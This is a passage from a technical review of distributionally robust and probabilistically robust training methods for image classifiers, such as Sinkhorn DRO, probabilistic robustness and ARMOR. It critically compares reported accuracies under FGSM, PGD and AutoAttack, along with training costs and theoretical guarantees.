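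φ-divergence DRO also did about as well as ERM in a second test, which used logistic regression on 250 features that a pretrained ResNet-50 extracted from CIFAR-10 images. Under FGSM attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.02, accuracy was 45.7% for ERM, 46.1% for φ-divergence DRO, 54.0% for Sinkhorn DRO and 58.1% for generalized Sinkhorn DRO. On clean data, accuracy was 75.3% for the generalized version and 77.1% for ordinary Sinkhorn DRO.

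Some of the attack results look unreliable, although Yang and colleagues computed the attacks on the fully trained models. PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM at the same limit, yet at 0.02 all four LeNet models were more accurate under PGD. The momentum attack at 0.01 reduced ERM's accuracy to 20.2%, while PGD at five times that limit left it at 34.3%. Either the limits don't mean the same thing for the two attacks or PGD missed many of the possible errors. AutoAttack would help settle this, but neither test used it.

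Differences in training may explain some of the generalized method's lead on MNIST. Its learning rate was 0.005, against 0.001 for the other three methods, and all four trained for the same number of epochs. ERM's clean accuracy of 95.5% is low for MNIST, where all the models in the tests by Sinha and colleagues reached at least 99%, so the baselines may have needed longer training. The choice of divergence probably matters less, since the KL version was about as robust as the χ² version in a separate comparison on logistic regression. The parameter λ had a large effect there, and training failed completely at λ = 0.01 and λ = 10.

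Both Sinkhorn methods also trained on noisy images, while ERM and φ-divergence DRO trained only on clean ones. The noise on MNIST had a standard deviation of 0.15 per pixel, and the generalized method used four samples at a time. Over 1,024 pixels, the noise has a typical length of 4.8, four times that of the largest Euclidean attack, but almost all of it points in harmless directions. The best of four samples moves the image only about 0.15 along any given direction, compared with 1.2 for the attack. As in the tests of the penalized search, there was no baseline trained on noise alone, so training on noise might account for much of the gain.

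### Missing comparison with adversarial training

None of these experiments includes PGD adversarial training. The closest baseline is the Wasserstein heuristic that Wang and colleagues ran on linear classifiers. Yang and colleagues give no training times for their method, so one can only estimate how its training time would compare.

On MNIST, the inner loop took 20 steps with four samples each. If every step draws new samples, as the published algorithm specifies, an update needs 80 forward passes and four backward passes per image. That is about 29 times as many arithmetic operations as ordinary training, compared with 7.7 times for ten-step PGD. If the code instead reuses the same four samples throughout the inner loop, the method needs only about four times as many. It could therefore take about half as much computation as adversarial training or nearly four times as much, depending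 on whether the code redraws the samples at each step.

*Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) instead proposes sampling from the worst-case distribution itself, using algorithms that find this distribution and the robust model together. This could reach harmful changes that draws from a fixed kernel miss. But the sampling steps must run in sequence, so the method may lose some of the speed that made random samples attractive.

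### Ambiguity sets from generative models

Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, define the ambiguity set using a generative model of the training data, such as a diffusion model, instead of a transport cost. The adversary may change the model's parameters as long as the model's reconstruction loss on the training data stays within a budget. The ambiguity set contains the distributions that these altered models generate.

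Wen and Yang prove that the reconstruction loss, plus terms that don't depend on the adversary's choice, bounds the KL divergence from the data to the generated distribution. The KL balls in earlier sections use the opposite direction. Suppose the adversary moves a tenth of the probability from the three points at 0, 1 and 2 to 2.4. The divergence from the new distribution to the data is infinite, but in the other direction it is only log(10/9), or about 0.11. The reversed divergence penalizes an adversary for giving the data too little probability but allows it to add new inputs.

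By itself, this divergence would let the adversary put that tenth anywhere, as total variation does. The generative model is supposed to keep the new examples realistic, but it doesn't keep them within ρ of a training image. So Wen and Yang aim at shifts between training and test data, and they say this goal differs from generating adversarial attacks. In their tests on series prediction and image classification, the method did better than earlier DRO methods that use generative models.

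The method also brings back a search, now over the generative model's parameters. Wen and Yang use policy optimization, a reinforcement learning technique, to adjust the generator so that it produces examples with higher loss. A diffusion model usually needs many network passes to generate one example, so this would probably take more computation than PGD.

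## Training for most perturbations instead of the worst one

Random samples rarely find the most harmful change to an image, but that matters less if the goal is to resist random changes. A model's probabilistic robustness at an input is the probability that its prediction stays correct after a random change drawn from a stated distribution within the limit ρ. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) explains it as the share of the ball around the input where the model makes no errors. Adversarial robustness requires the model to be correct everywhere in the ball.

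Papers report either the average of this probability over the test images or the share of test images for which it is at least 1 − α. With α = 0.01, an image counts toward that share if the model classifies at least 99% of its random perturbations correctly.

### Right on 99.9% of changes, with no robust accuracy

In the linear classifier with 1,000 pixels, an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.02 can lower the score of a 7 by 2. If each pixel instead changes by an independent random amount between −0.02 and 0.02, most of the effects cancel, and the change in the score has a standard deviation of only 0.037.

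| Score of the unaltered 7 | Chance that a random change causes an error | Change per pixel that an attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.113 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.005 |
| 1.5 | below 10⁻³⁶⁰ | 0.015 |

If the model's score for every test image is on the correct side of zero and between 0.113 and 1.9 away from it, the model correctly classifies at least 99.9% of random perturbations of each image. Its robust accuracy is still 0%, because every image has at least one allowed perturbation that the model misclassifies.

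*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) derives the corresponding formula for a linear classifier when the Euclidean length of the change is at most ρ. In n dimensions, the decision boundary only has to be about zρ/√n away, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this distance is 5.6% of ρ for a tolerance α of one in a thousand and 8.6% for one in a million. Both are far less than the distance ρ that an attacker can move the image.

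Their main theoretical result relies on the same formula. For two classes with normally distributed inputs, the accuracy that a linear classifier gives up for probabilistic robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the accuracy it gives up for adversarial robustness doesn't vanish. Robey and colleagues present this as avoiding the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But the probabilistic requirement shrinks at the same rate, so in high dimensions the classifier gives up little accuracy because little robustness is required of it.

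### Averaging the worst share of losses

Robey and colleagues first replace the largest loss in the ball with a quantile, the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction α of the ball. For the data point at 2, where a spike of 10 covers a tenth of the interval, α = 0.2 gives a quantile of 2.3, so the spike does not affect it.

Quantiles are hard to optimize, so the training method uses the average of the worst share α of the losses, which is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile. This is the indicator choice of φ, and it gives 6.20 for the same point. Its dual form is

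inf over μ of μ + E[max(L − μ, 0)]/α.

For each image, the algorithm draws random perturbations and adjusts μ until about a fraction α of the losses exceed it. It then updates the model with the gradients of those losses. The table shows some CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Images right on at least 99% of random changes (%) |
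| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Ordinary, with random noise | 94.21 | 1.08 | 79.19 |
| Log-mean-exp | 93.19 | 8.93 | 76.46 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| TRADES | 80.42 | 48.54 | 78.65 |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

The method kept nearly all of the clean accuracy and did best under random perturbations, but its robust accuracy was even lower than that of ordinary training. On MNIST, its accuracy under PGD was 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for PGD training.

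The log-mean-exp row might show how the KL-penalized search of Wang and colleagues performs on CIFAR-10, where they never tested it. Robey and colleagues write this baseline as the same formula, averaged over random changes to each input, and warn that its gradients become unstable as the penalty weakens. But they cite tilted ERM for it, which normally reweights training examples, so the row may not measure the penalized search.

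It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from concentrating on the worst losses. Robey and colleagues tried values of α up to 4 and found that larger values tended to give better probabilistic robustness, perhaps because training was unstable when α was small. At α = 1 or more, every sampled loss counts equally, so the method just trains on 20 noisy copies of each image.

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, found that this training objective lets a model misclassify an unaltered image without penalty, as long as it classifies nearly all the nearby perturbed versions correctly. Robey and colleagues intended the solutions to lie between those of ordinary and adversarial training, but because of this flaw they don't have to. Bungert and colleagues propose counting an image as an error if the model misclassifies the original or more than a share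 α of the perturbed versions.

### The cost, and a second look at the results

Robey and colleagues say their method has a "considerably lower computational cost" than adversarial training, but they give no training times. With 20 random changes per image, the method needs at least 20 passes per update, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the times as part of a benchmark of 229 models on seven datasets. The table shows its CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18. AT-PR runs several PGD attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example with the widest region of errors around it. The fourth column is a share of only the images that the model classifies correctly when unperturbed, so the fifth multiplies it by clean accuracy to give a share of all test images.

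| Training method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Right on at least 99% of changes, correct images only (%) | Same, all images (%) | Seconds per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0 | 89.82 | 85.2 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0 | 94.90 | 89.4 | 3 |
| Worst-share average | 89.91 | 0 | 92.56 | 83.2 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 98.01 | 82.2 | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 48.99 | 98.22 | 81.9 | 25 |
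| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 98.24 | 84.8 | 160 |

Robey and colleagues' method took twice as long as PGD training and 20 times as long as ordinary training. Training on a single noisy copy of each image took a twentieth as long as their method and did better on both measures of probabilistic robustness.

The worst-share model also kept 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD but had 0% under AutoAttack. Training had apparently made its gradients less useful to PGD without making the model robust.

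*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and does so better than methods designed for the purpose. At 8/255, the comparison depends on which images are counted. PGD training beats noise training on images that the model classifies correctly before perturbation, but noise training is about seven points ahead on all test images because it loses so little clean accuracy. Both measures are valid, but the fifth column is closer to robust accuracy, which also counts all images.

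The case for adversarial training is stronger when the noise is larger than in training. Under uniform noise of up to 0.12 per colour value, almost four times the training limit, the PGD model stayed correct for 94.85% of perturbations and the noise-trained model for 70.48%. PGD training still leads when these rates are multiplied by each model's clean accuracy, by about 80% to 66%.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

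Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a training method from a KL divergence between two distributions over images:

- The distance distribution N favours images close to the original x. Its density at x′ is proportional to exp(−c₁ × squared distance from x), which makes it a Gaussian.
- The victim distribution V favours images that the classifier gets wrong. Its density is proportional to exp(c₂L(x′)), divided by a constant Z that makes the total probability 1.

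Adversarial examples lie where the two densities overlap, so Zhang and colleagues draw them from the product of the densities. This product is also the worst-case distribution for a KL-penalized adversary with N as the reference distribution and η = 1/c₂.

Pushing N and V apart should leave fewer adversarial examples. To make this precise, expand the divergence:

KL(N ‖ V) = −H − c₂E[L] + log Z.

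Here H is the entropy of N, which doesn't depend on the model, and E[L] is the average loss under random changes drawn from N. When the model makes an error, the correct class has at most half of the probability, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or 0.69. The average loss is therefore at least 0.69 times the chance of an error, and

probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − E[L]/log 2.

The paper's bound is this inequality with two substitutions. It writes c₂E[L] as log Z − H − KL(N ‖ V), and it replaces log 2 with the smallest loss at any error, which may be higher. For example, an average loss of 0.05 under noise guarantees a probabilistic robustness of at least 92.8%.

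Z is intractable for a neural network because it is an integral over all possible images. But log Z cancels in the objective, KL(N ‖ V) − log Z, leaving −H − c₂E[L]. Maximizing this is tractable because it means minimizing the average loss on randomly perturbed images. One noisy copy per image would give an unbiased estimate of the gradient with the same amount of computation as ordinary training.

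### How the attack comes back

Zhang and colleagues instead sample adversarial examples and weight them in proportion to exp(−c₂L) to correct for the sampling. The weights cancel the factor exp(c₂L) in the product density. As the number of samples per image grows, the result converges to the gradient of training on noise.

In practice, the method draws one adversarial example per image and normalizes the weights across the batch. These weights would favour easy images. With c₂ = 0.42, an image with a loss of 5 would get about an eighth of the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues replace c₂ in the weights with β = 0.001. The harder image then gets 99.5% of the weight of the easier one, so the loss is almost a plain average over adversarial examples. The result is adversarial training with slightly more weight on images with low loss, the opposite of what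 a distributionally robust adversary would do.

An appendix shows that, when batches are large, this version optimizes the log-mean-exp objective with η = 1/(c₂ − β), or about 2.4, on training data reweighted slightly towards less vulnerable images. The lower bound on probabilistic robustness still holds, but it is loosest when β is near zero and tightest when β = c₂, where the objective is training on noise.

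The sampler also departs from the theory by adding too little noise. It uses Langevin dynamics, which alternates gradient steps with random noise. With the published step size of 0.3, sampling from the intended density would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 per step, but the experiments use 0.001. The procedure is therefore close to gradient ascent on the loss minus a squared-distance penalty, the search that Sinha and colleagues used for Wasserstein balls.

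The method keeps the attack loop but runs it for 100 steps, compared with 10 for the baselines. By operation count, an update takes about 68 times as much computation as in ordinary training and nearly nine times as much as in ten-step PGD. Zhang and colleagues report about seven minutes per CIFAR-10 epoch on one GPU, or nearly 12 hours for 100 epochs, and acknowledge the extra computation.

### What the extra steps bought

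The experiments used two networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with PGD, TRADES, MART, AT-PR and three other adversarial training methods as baselines. In the table, each arrow goes from the result for PGD training to the result for the new method. The last two columns give average probabilistic robustness under random noise of scale 0.2, more than six times the attack limit of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD attack (%) | Random noise (%) | Best baseline, random noise (%) |
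| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.00 → 82.44 | 45.80 → 32.53 | 77.03 → 80.62 | 78.77 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 76.49 → 78.26 | 46.54 → 31.94 | 79.98 → 82.19 | 81.93 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.50 → 53.54 | 22.48 → 17.50 | 46.90 → 59.78 | 56.24 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 49.55 → 49.95 | 24.04 → 17.26 | 58.99 → 67.12 | 66.51 |

The new method had the highest probabilistic robustness in all four settings, beating the best baseline by 0.3 to 3.5 points. At a noise scale of 0.1, the lead was at most 0.4 points. Zhang and colleagues call the loss of worst-case robustness "nominal", although it was 13 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. They didn't run AutoAttack, which might have lowered the measured worst-case robustness further.

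They attribute much of the gain to the weights. Removing them lowered the WideResNet's probabilistic robustness on CIFAR-100 from 67.12% to 63.98% but made no difference for the ResNet-18. Weights that differ by half a percent seem unlikely to produce a three-point gain, and variation between training runs could explain it. In another comparison, adding the weights to FGSM training raised a WideResNet's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 42.63%, apparently because the run without them collapsed and the other didn't.

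The missing baseline is training on random noise at the scale used in the test. This training directly minimizes the quantity in the bound and takes one pass per update.

### Which goal is the right one

The case for a probabilistic goal is strongest when nobody is trying to cause an error. Zhao treats worst-case robustness as a security goal and probabilistic robustness as a safety goal for benign settings, where engineers already work with failure rates. A nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, for example, must stay within a set probability of failure per demand. Requiring that no harmful input exist would impose a stricter standard than the rest of the system has to meet. Robey and colleagues add that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs to guard against rare ones.

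A model with 99.9% probabilistic robustness but no robust accuracy is still vulnerable to a deliberate attacker, who needs only one perturbation that causes an error and can use gradients to find it. An attacker without access to gradients can keep trying random perturbations. If one in 1,000 causes an error, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

*PRBench* suggests that there may be little practical need for separate probabilistic methods if adversarial training protects against both the worst perturbation and most others. That is reasonable for a system that faces attacks and can accept a loss of about ten points of clean accuracy. If only small random noise matters, noise training gives more correct answers than adversarial training and takes a tenth of the training time.

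A safety case also needs a more precise measurement than these experiments provide. They test 100 random changes per image, and a model that fails on one change in 1,000 will make no errors in 90% of such tests. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free samples per image. Zhao lists more efficient estimators, including one that estimates the probability of a rare failure from a series of more common events.

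The distribution of perturbations matters as much as the number of samples. Zhao argues that it should match the conditions in which the system will operate. Independent noise on every pixel is easy to sample, but a car's camera is more likely to capture rain, glare or a tilted sign. High probabilistic robustness to pixel noise doesn't show how often the model will fail in those cases.

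## ARMOR: moving and reweighting adversarial examples together

ARMOR (Adversarially Robust Models with Optimal-Transport-Regularized Divergences) keeps the attack of adversarial training and uses a φ-divergence to weight each adversarial example. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025) build it on a single distance that penalizes the adversary for both moving and reweighting the training examples. Optimal transport is the theory behind the Wasserstein distances.

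### A distance in two stages

Suppose the adversary wants to turn the training data P into another distribution Q. It first reweights P to get an intermediate distribution R, at a cost of D(R, P), where D is a φ-divergence. It then moves the probability in R to form Q, at a cost of C(R, Q), the average cost of the cheapest transport plan. The combined distance is the lowest total over all choices of R:

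D_c(Q, P) = inf over R of D(R, P) + C(R, Q).

The adversary can skip either stage, so the combined distance is never larger than the divergence alone or the transport cost alone.

Suppose P has equal weights on the three points at 0, 1 and 2, and Q has weights 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 at 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1. The KL divergence from P to Q is infinite because Q has no probability at the original points. With squared distance as the cost, the cost of transport alone is 0.524, mostly because some probability must move more than one unit. The total cost of the two stages together is 0.153, which is 0.143 for changing the weights plus 0.01 for moving every point by 0.1.

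A ball in this distance therefore contains distributions that a pure divergence ball or a pure Wasserstein ball of similar size leaves out. For example, ARMOR's adversary can make a difficult class of images more common and also alter its images.

The next table shows the effect on the worst expected loss when the loss equals the position, with and without a spike of 10 between 2.35 and 2.45. The combined ball uses a KL radius of 0.143 and lets each point move by up to 0.5 without penalty.

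| Ambiguity set | Without the spike | With the spike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL ball | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| ∞-Wasserstein ball | 1.5 | 4 |
| Combined ball | 1.93 | 6.36 |

Multiplying the transport cost by a constant r changes the balance between moving examples and reweighting them. Birrell and Ebrahimi prove that the distance approaches the pure divergence as r grows, and that the distance divided by r approaches the pure transport cost as r shrinks. The constant has no effect under the hard limit of ordinary adversarial training, where the transport cost of every move is either zero or infinite. The radius of the ball then controls only the reweighting, and a radius of zero gives ordinary adversarial training.

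### Deriving the dual

The adversary has to keep the combined distance at or below a radius δ. As with the Wasserstein ball, a price λ on this budget turns the constraint into a penalty. The worst expected loss equals

inf over λ > 0 of λδ + the maximum over Q and R of [expected loss under Q − λD(R, P) − λC(R, Q)].

Now fix R and consider only the movement. The best the adversary can do with the probability at x is to send it to the x′ that maximizes the loss minus the price of the move. Call the value it reaches the adversarial loss of x:

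A(x) = the maximum over x′ of L(x′) − λc(x, x′).

This is the same search that Wasserstein training requires, and an attack has to approximate it. What remains is to choose R:

maximize over R the expected value of A under R, minus λD(R, P).

That is the penalized reweighting problem for clean data, with adversarial losses in place of clean ones and λ as the penalty strength. Its dual needs one more number, μ, so the whole problem becomes

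inf over λ > 0 and μ of λδ + μ + the average over the data of (λφ)*(A(x) − μ).

For the KL divergence, this is λδ plus the log-mean-exp objective for the adversarial losses, with η = λ. The same λ penalizes both moving an example and reweighting it, so lowering λ lets the adversary do more of both.

Birrell and Ebrahimi's proof requires only that the loss has an upper or a lower bound, the divergence is convex, and the penalty for leaving an input unchanged is zero. The loss doesn't have to be concave in the input. But the formula assumes that the attack finds the true maximum A(x), so in practice it has the same weakness as PGD training.

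### How the weights behave

At the optimal λ and μ, the weight of a training example x is 1/n times the derivative of φ*, the convex conjugate of φ, at (A(x) − μ)/λ. The weight never decreases as the adversarial loss A(x) increases. Under the KL divergence, every example has positive weight.

Birrell and Ebrahimi also use α-divergences, with φ(t) = (t^α − 1)/(α(α − 1)) for α > 1. With these divergences, any example whose adversarial loss is below μ gets zero weight. Suppose three attacked examples have losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 10, with α = 2 and λ = 3. The best μ is 1.25 and the weights are 0, 0.03 and 0.97. The first example has no effect on this update, but it can affect later ones if its loss rises or μ falls. An earlier method also reweighted adversarial examples, but it set the weights by hand from a rough measure of each image's distance to the decision boundary.

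Hu and colleagues' first theorem about reweighting clean data extends to adversarial examples when each move has a hard limit. An image counts as an error if any allowed change makes the model misclassify it. The worst-case error over the combined ball ranks models in the same order as ordinary robust error, so the larger ambiguity set doesn't change which model has the best robust accuracy. In a KL ball of radius 0.1, for example, a robust error of 48% becomes about 70%, and one of 50% becomes about 72%.

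Any gain in robust accuracy must therefore come from the change in the training loss. With cross-entropy, a KL divergence and λ fixed at 1, ARMOR minimizes the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class under attack. An image with p = 0.5 contributes 2, and one with p = 0.01 contributes 100. This shifts training towards the images that an attack damages most, which may help, but it also gives mislabelled images more influence.

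### Adding it to existing methods

ARMOR changes how training combines the losses in a batch, so it works with many loss functions. The TRADES and MART losses compare a clean image with its attacked version. To fit them into the framework, Birrell and Ebrahimi give each data point two copies of its image and set an infinite cost for moving one of them, so the adversary can move only the other. The loss can then use both copies.

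| Version | Loss | Cost of moving an image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARMOR-TRADES | clean cross-entropy plus a KL term between the predictions | zero within ρ, infinite beyond |
| ARMOR-MART | modified cross-entropy under attack plus a KL term that counts more for images with low clean confidence | zero within ρ, infinite beyond |
| ARMOR-UDR | cross-entropy on clean and attacked images | zero within ρ, rising with the square of the excess beyond |

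PGD training on a mix of clean and attacked images fits the same scheme, using the hard limit and the loss in the last row.

For each batch, the training procedure is:

1. Add noise to every image, then take several gradient steps that raise L(x′) − λc(x, x′).
2. Compute the adversarial losses and take a gradient step on λ and, unless the divergence is KL, on μ.
3. Update the model using the gradient of the dual objective, which weights the examples as described above.

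The KL version's objective contains the log of a batch average, so it has the downward bias that Levy and colleagues found for weights computed within a batch. The α version carries μ over between batches. For fixed λ and μ, its objective is a plain average over examples, which removes that source of bias.

Birrell and Ebrahimi generally got the best results by mixing the reweighted loss with an ordinary average over clean images. The average keeps every image in the update, including those the divergence gives no weight.

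The framework can also restrict the adversary to one class. In malware detection, for example, a developer may want to guard against disguised malware but not against harmless files altered to look malicious. Training then uses the ordinary loss for harmless files and the ARMOR objective for malware.

### What it adds to the cost

Steps 2 and 3 use losses that the update already computes. They add one or two scalar variables, whatever the size of the network, and Birrell and Ebrahimi describe the extra computation as marginal. They give no training times, but the number of passes supports their description. ARMOR-TRADES with ten attack steps needs about 12 passes per update, the same as TRADES. Adding clean images to a method that trains only on attacked ones takes one more pass, which raises ten-step PGD from 11 to 12.

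The attack in step 1 still accounts for most of the computation, so ARMOR is an addition to adversarial training, not a faster replacement for it. It is more useful to compare it with other small additions, such as weight averaging.

### First tests on MNIST

*Adversarially Robust Deep Learning with Optimal-Transport-Regularized Divergences* (2023), the first version of the paper, reported 98.18% accuracy on MNIST under a 40-step PGD attack. It also reported that, in malware detection with binary features, ARMOR improved accuracy under a 50-step attack by 37.0% over the best earlier adversarial training method and cut the false negative rate by 51.1%.

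The 2025 version compares several divergences on MNIST. "Mixed" means that training also used the ordinary loss on clean images.

| Training method | Clean (%) | FGSM attack (%) | PGD attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.01 | 52.76 | 25.36 |
| FGSM | 99.05 | 97.45 | 96.63 |
| PGD | 99.15 | 97.26 | 97.10 |
| ARMOR, α-divergence | 99.15 | 97.63 | 97.31 |
| ARMOR, α-divergence, mixed | 99.30 | 98.25 | 98.05 |
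| ARMOR, KL, mixed | 99.09 | 98.23 | 98.11 |
| ARMOR, Rényi divergence, mixed | 98.87 | 97.55 | 97.32 |

The choice between KL and an α-divergence made almost no difference. The Rényi divergence, which is not a φ-divergence but has a similar dual, did somewhat worse.

Without clean images, the α version was only 0.21 points better than PGD training under the PGD attack. Adding clean images brought another 0.74 points. The table has no baseline that adds clean images to PGD training, so the clean images could account for much of the gain.

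An ablation gives better evidence that the weights help. Birrell and Ebrahimi blended the adversarial weights with equal weights and gradually reduced the adversarial share to zero, which leaves a method that only moves the examples. Accuracy fell significantly, both under attack and on clean images.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For the main experiments, Birrell and Ebrahimi closely followed the set-up of Bui and colleagues, who developed UDR. Birrell and Ebrahimi kept the same transport costs to isolate the effect of the reweighting. They tested the models against AutoAttack and a 200-step PGD attack. "UDR" alone refers to the UDR version of PGD training, and all figures are percentages.

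| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD training | 86.4 | 72.4 | 42.5 | 39.3 | 46.0 | 41.7 |
| UDR | 81.7 | 73.5 | 48.4 | 41.9 | 52.9 | 45.1 |
| ARMOR-UDR | 80.3 | 70.5 | 48.6 | 43.8 | 53.6 | 46.7 |
| TRADES | 80.8 | 68.1 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
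| UDR-TRADES | 84.4 | 69.6 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| ARMOR-TRADES | 80.8 | 67.1 | 51.8 | 49.9 | 53.8 | 50.3 |
| MART | 81.9 | 68.1 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 49.8 |
| UDR-MART | 80.1 | 67.5 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 52.0 |
| ARMOR-MART | 81.0 | 65.5 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 56.2 | 52.1 |

The abstract's improvements of 1.9% and 2.1% under AutoAttack are ARMOR-TRADES's percentage-point gains over UDR-TRADES. ARMOR-TRADES uses the hard limit, so plain TRADES is the closer comparison, and ARMOR-TRADES beats it by more, 2.7 and 3.2 points. ARMOR-MART beats plain MART by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on CIFAR-100.

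Compared with the methods it extends, ARMOR has the same clean accuracy for TRADES on CIFAR-10 but is 0.9 to 3.0 points lower in the other comparisons. On CIFAR-10, ARMOR-TRADES is 1.9 points more accurate than UDR-TRADES under AutoAttack but 3.6 points less accurate on clean images, so someone who expects few attacks might well prefer UDR-TRADES.

The CIFAR-10 figures are in the usual range for a limit of 8/255, but the CIFAR-100 figures are much higher than usual. In *FastAT Benchmark*, PGD training reached only 21.44% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, compared with 39.3% here. The CIFAR-100 attacks were therefore probably limited to smaller changes, and the robust accuracies on the two datasets aren't comparable.

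A more serious problem is that most of the baselines come from other people's training runs. Birrell and Ebrahimi took the figures for PGD training, TRADES, MART and their UDR versions from Bui and colleagues. They trained only the UDR version of PGD themselves, using the published code, and got 48.4% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, while Bui and colleagues had reported 44.8%. This 3.6-point difference for the same method is larger than any of ARMOR's gains over TRADES and MART on CIFAR-10.

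In the one comparison where Birrell and Ebrahimi trained both models, ARMOR raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 points. This gain is too small to distinguish from chance, because an accuracy near 50% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a point. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 1.9 points, but accuracy on clean images fell by 3.0 points.

They don't report how many times they trained each model, and the results have no error bars. A workshop poster, *Adversarially Robust Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2024), gives the same clean and PGD accuracy for ARMOR-TRADES on CIFAR-10 but 51.4% under AutoAttack, 0.4 points below the later figure. The poster identifies the divergence in these tests as an α-divergence.

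All six ARMOR models had higher AutoAttack accuracy than the methods they extend, which is encouraging, but establishing the size of the gain would take several runs of each method under one protocol. That protocol should include weight averaging, because reweighting might add less to a model that already uses it.

### Two related ways to combine the costs

Two other groups published similar combinations in 2023. Liu, Van Parys and Lam developed smoothed φ-divergences, which take the smallest φ-divergence possible within a fixed limit on transport. ARMOR's distance instead adds a transport term to a φ-divergence term, so an adversary can move examples less and reweight them more, or the reverse. ARMOR-TRADES removes this trade-off by setting a hard limit ρ on movement, within which movement adds nothing to the distance. Its distance therefore has the same structure as a smoothed φ-divergence.

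Liu and colleagues mainly wanted statistical guarantees for new data, while Birrell and Ebrahimi wanted a training method. The smoothed approach guarantees, with high probability, that the worst-case loss computed from a sample is at least as high as the population's worst-case loss. This provides a safety margin but doesn't show that the two losses converge as the sample grows.

The other approach, by Blanchet, Kuhn, Li and Taskesen, uses conditional moment constraints. It gives each data point a weight and defines one transport cost for changing both the point's position and its weight. For φ-divergences, a suitable choice of this cost gives the same final optimization problem as ARMOR. Birrell and Ebrahimi say that neither framework clearly contains the other, since their own also covers Rényi divergences and it is unclear whether the other can. The ARMOR paper is more distinctive in applying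 the shared objective to adversarial training and testing it.

### Statistical guarantees

In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) study how well ARMOR's objective on n training examples approximates its objective on the whole population. One theorem bounds the difference between the lowest worst-case loss any model can reach on the sample and the lowest any model can reach on the population. Another shows that the model trained on the sample has close to the lowest possible worst-case loss on the population, apart from any error from imperfect optimization.

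For suitable costs and model classes, the gap shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), slightly more slowly than the usual 1/√n. The bound doesn't depend on the radius of the ball, which matters because adversarial training keeps the radius fixed as the data accumulate. Some earlier bounds for Wasserstein balls either grew as the radius shrank or never reached zero.

The theorems for the combined distance assume that:

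- there are finitely many labels, and each has a positive probability;
- the loss lies between 0 and some maximum β, and changes at a limited rate as the input changes;
- the cost of moving an image is finite for any two images with the same label, and never exceeds some maximum M.

The dual divides by λ, so a small sampling error could have a huge effect when λ is close to zero. The assumptions about labels and moving costs address this problem. When λ is small, the penalty for moving an image is also small, so the adversary can move any image to the worst image with the same label. At least one whole class then has an adversarial loss close to the maximum, which keeps μ in a limited range. The proof also allows for the small chance that a sample contains too few examples of that class.

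The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. With 50,000 images in ten equally common classes, a KL divergence, β = 3 and M = 1, the bound guarantees with 95% probability only that the gap in the loss is at most about 0.5, even without the term for the complexity of the network. The allowed gap grows like e^M, so M = 5 would make it larger than β and the bound would be uninformative. UDR's soft cost adds up penalties over all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, so its M could be far above 5.

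The assumptions also exclude ARMOR-TRADES and ARMOR-MART, the versions with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, because both set an infinite transport cost for moving an image further than ρ. Both also need an unchanged copy of each image, which Birrell and Shen treat as part of the label, so the set of labels is no longer finite. Birrell and Shen's separate theorems for transport without reweighting allow both the infinite cost and the extra copy, so they cover ordinary TRADES and MART when the loss meets the other conditions.

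## WARDEN: reweighting adversarial prompts for language models

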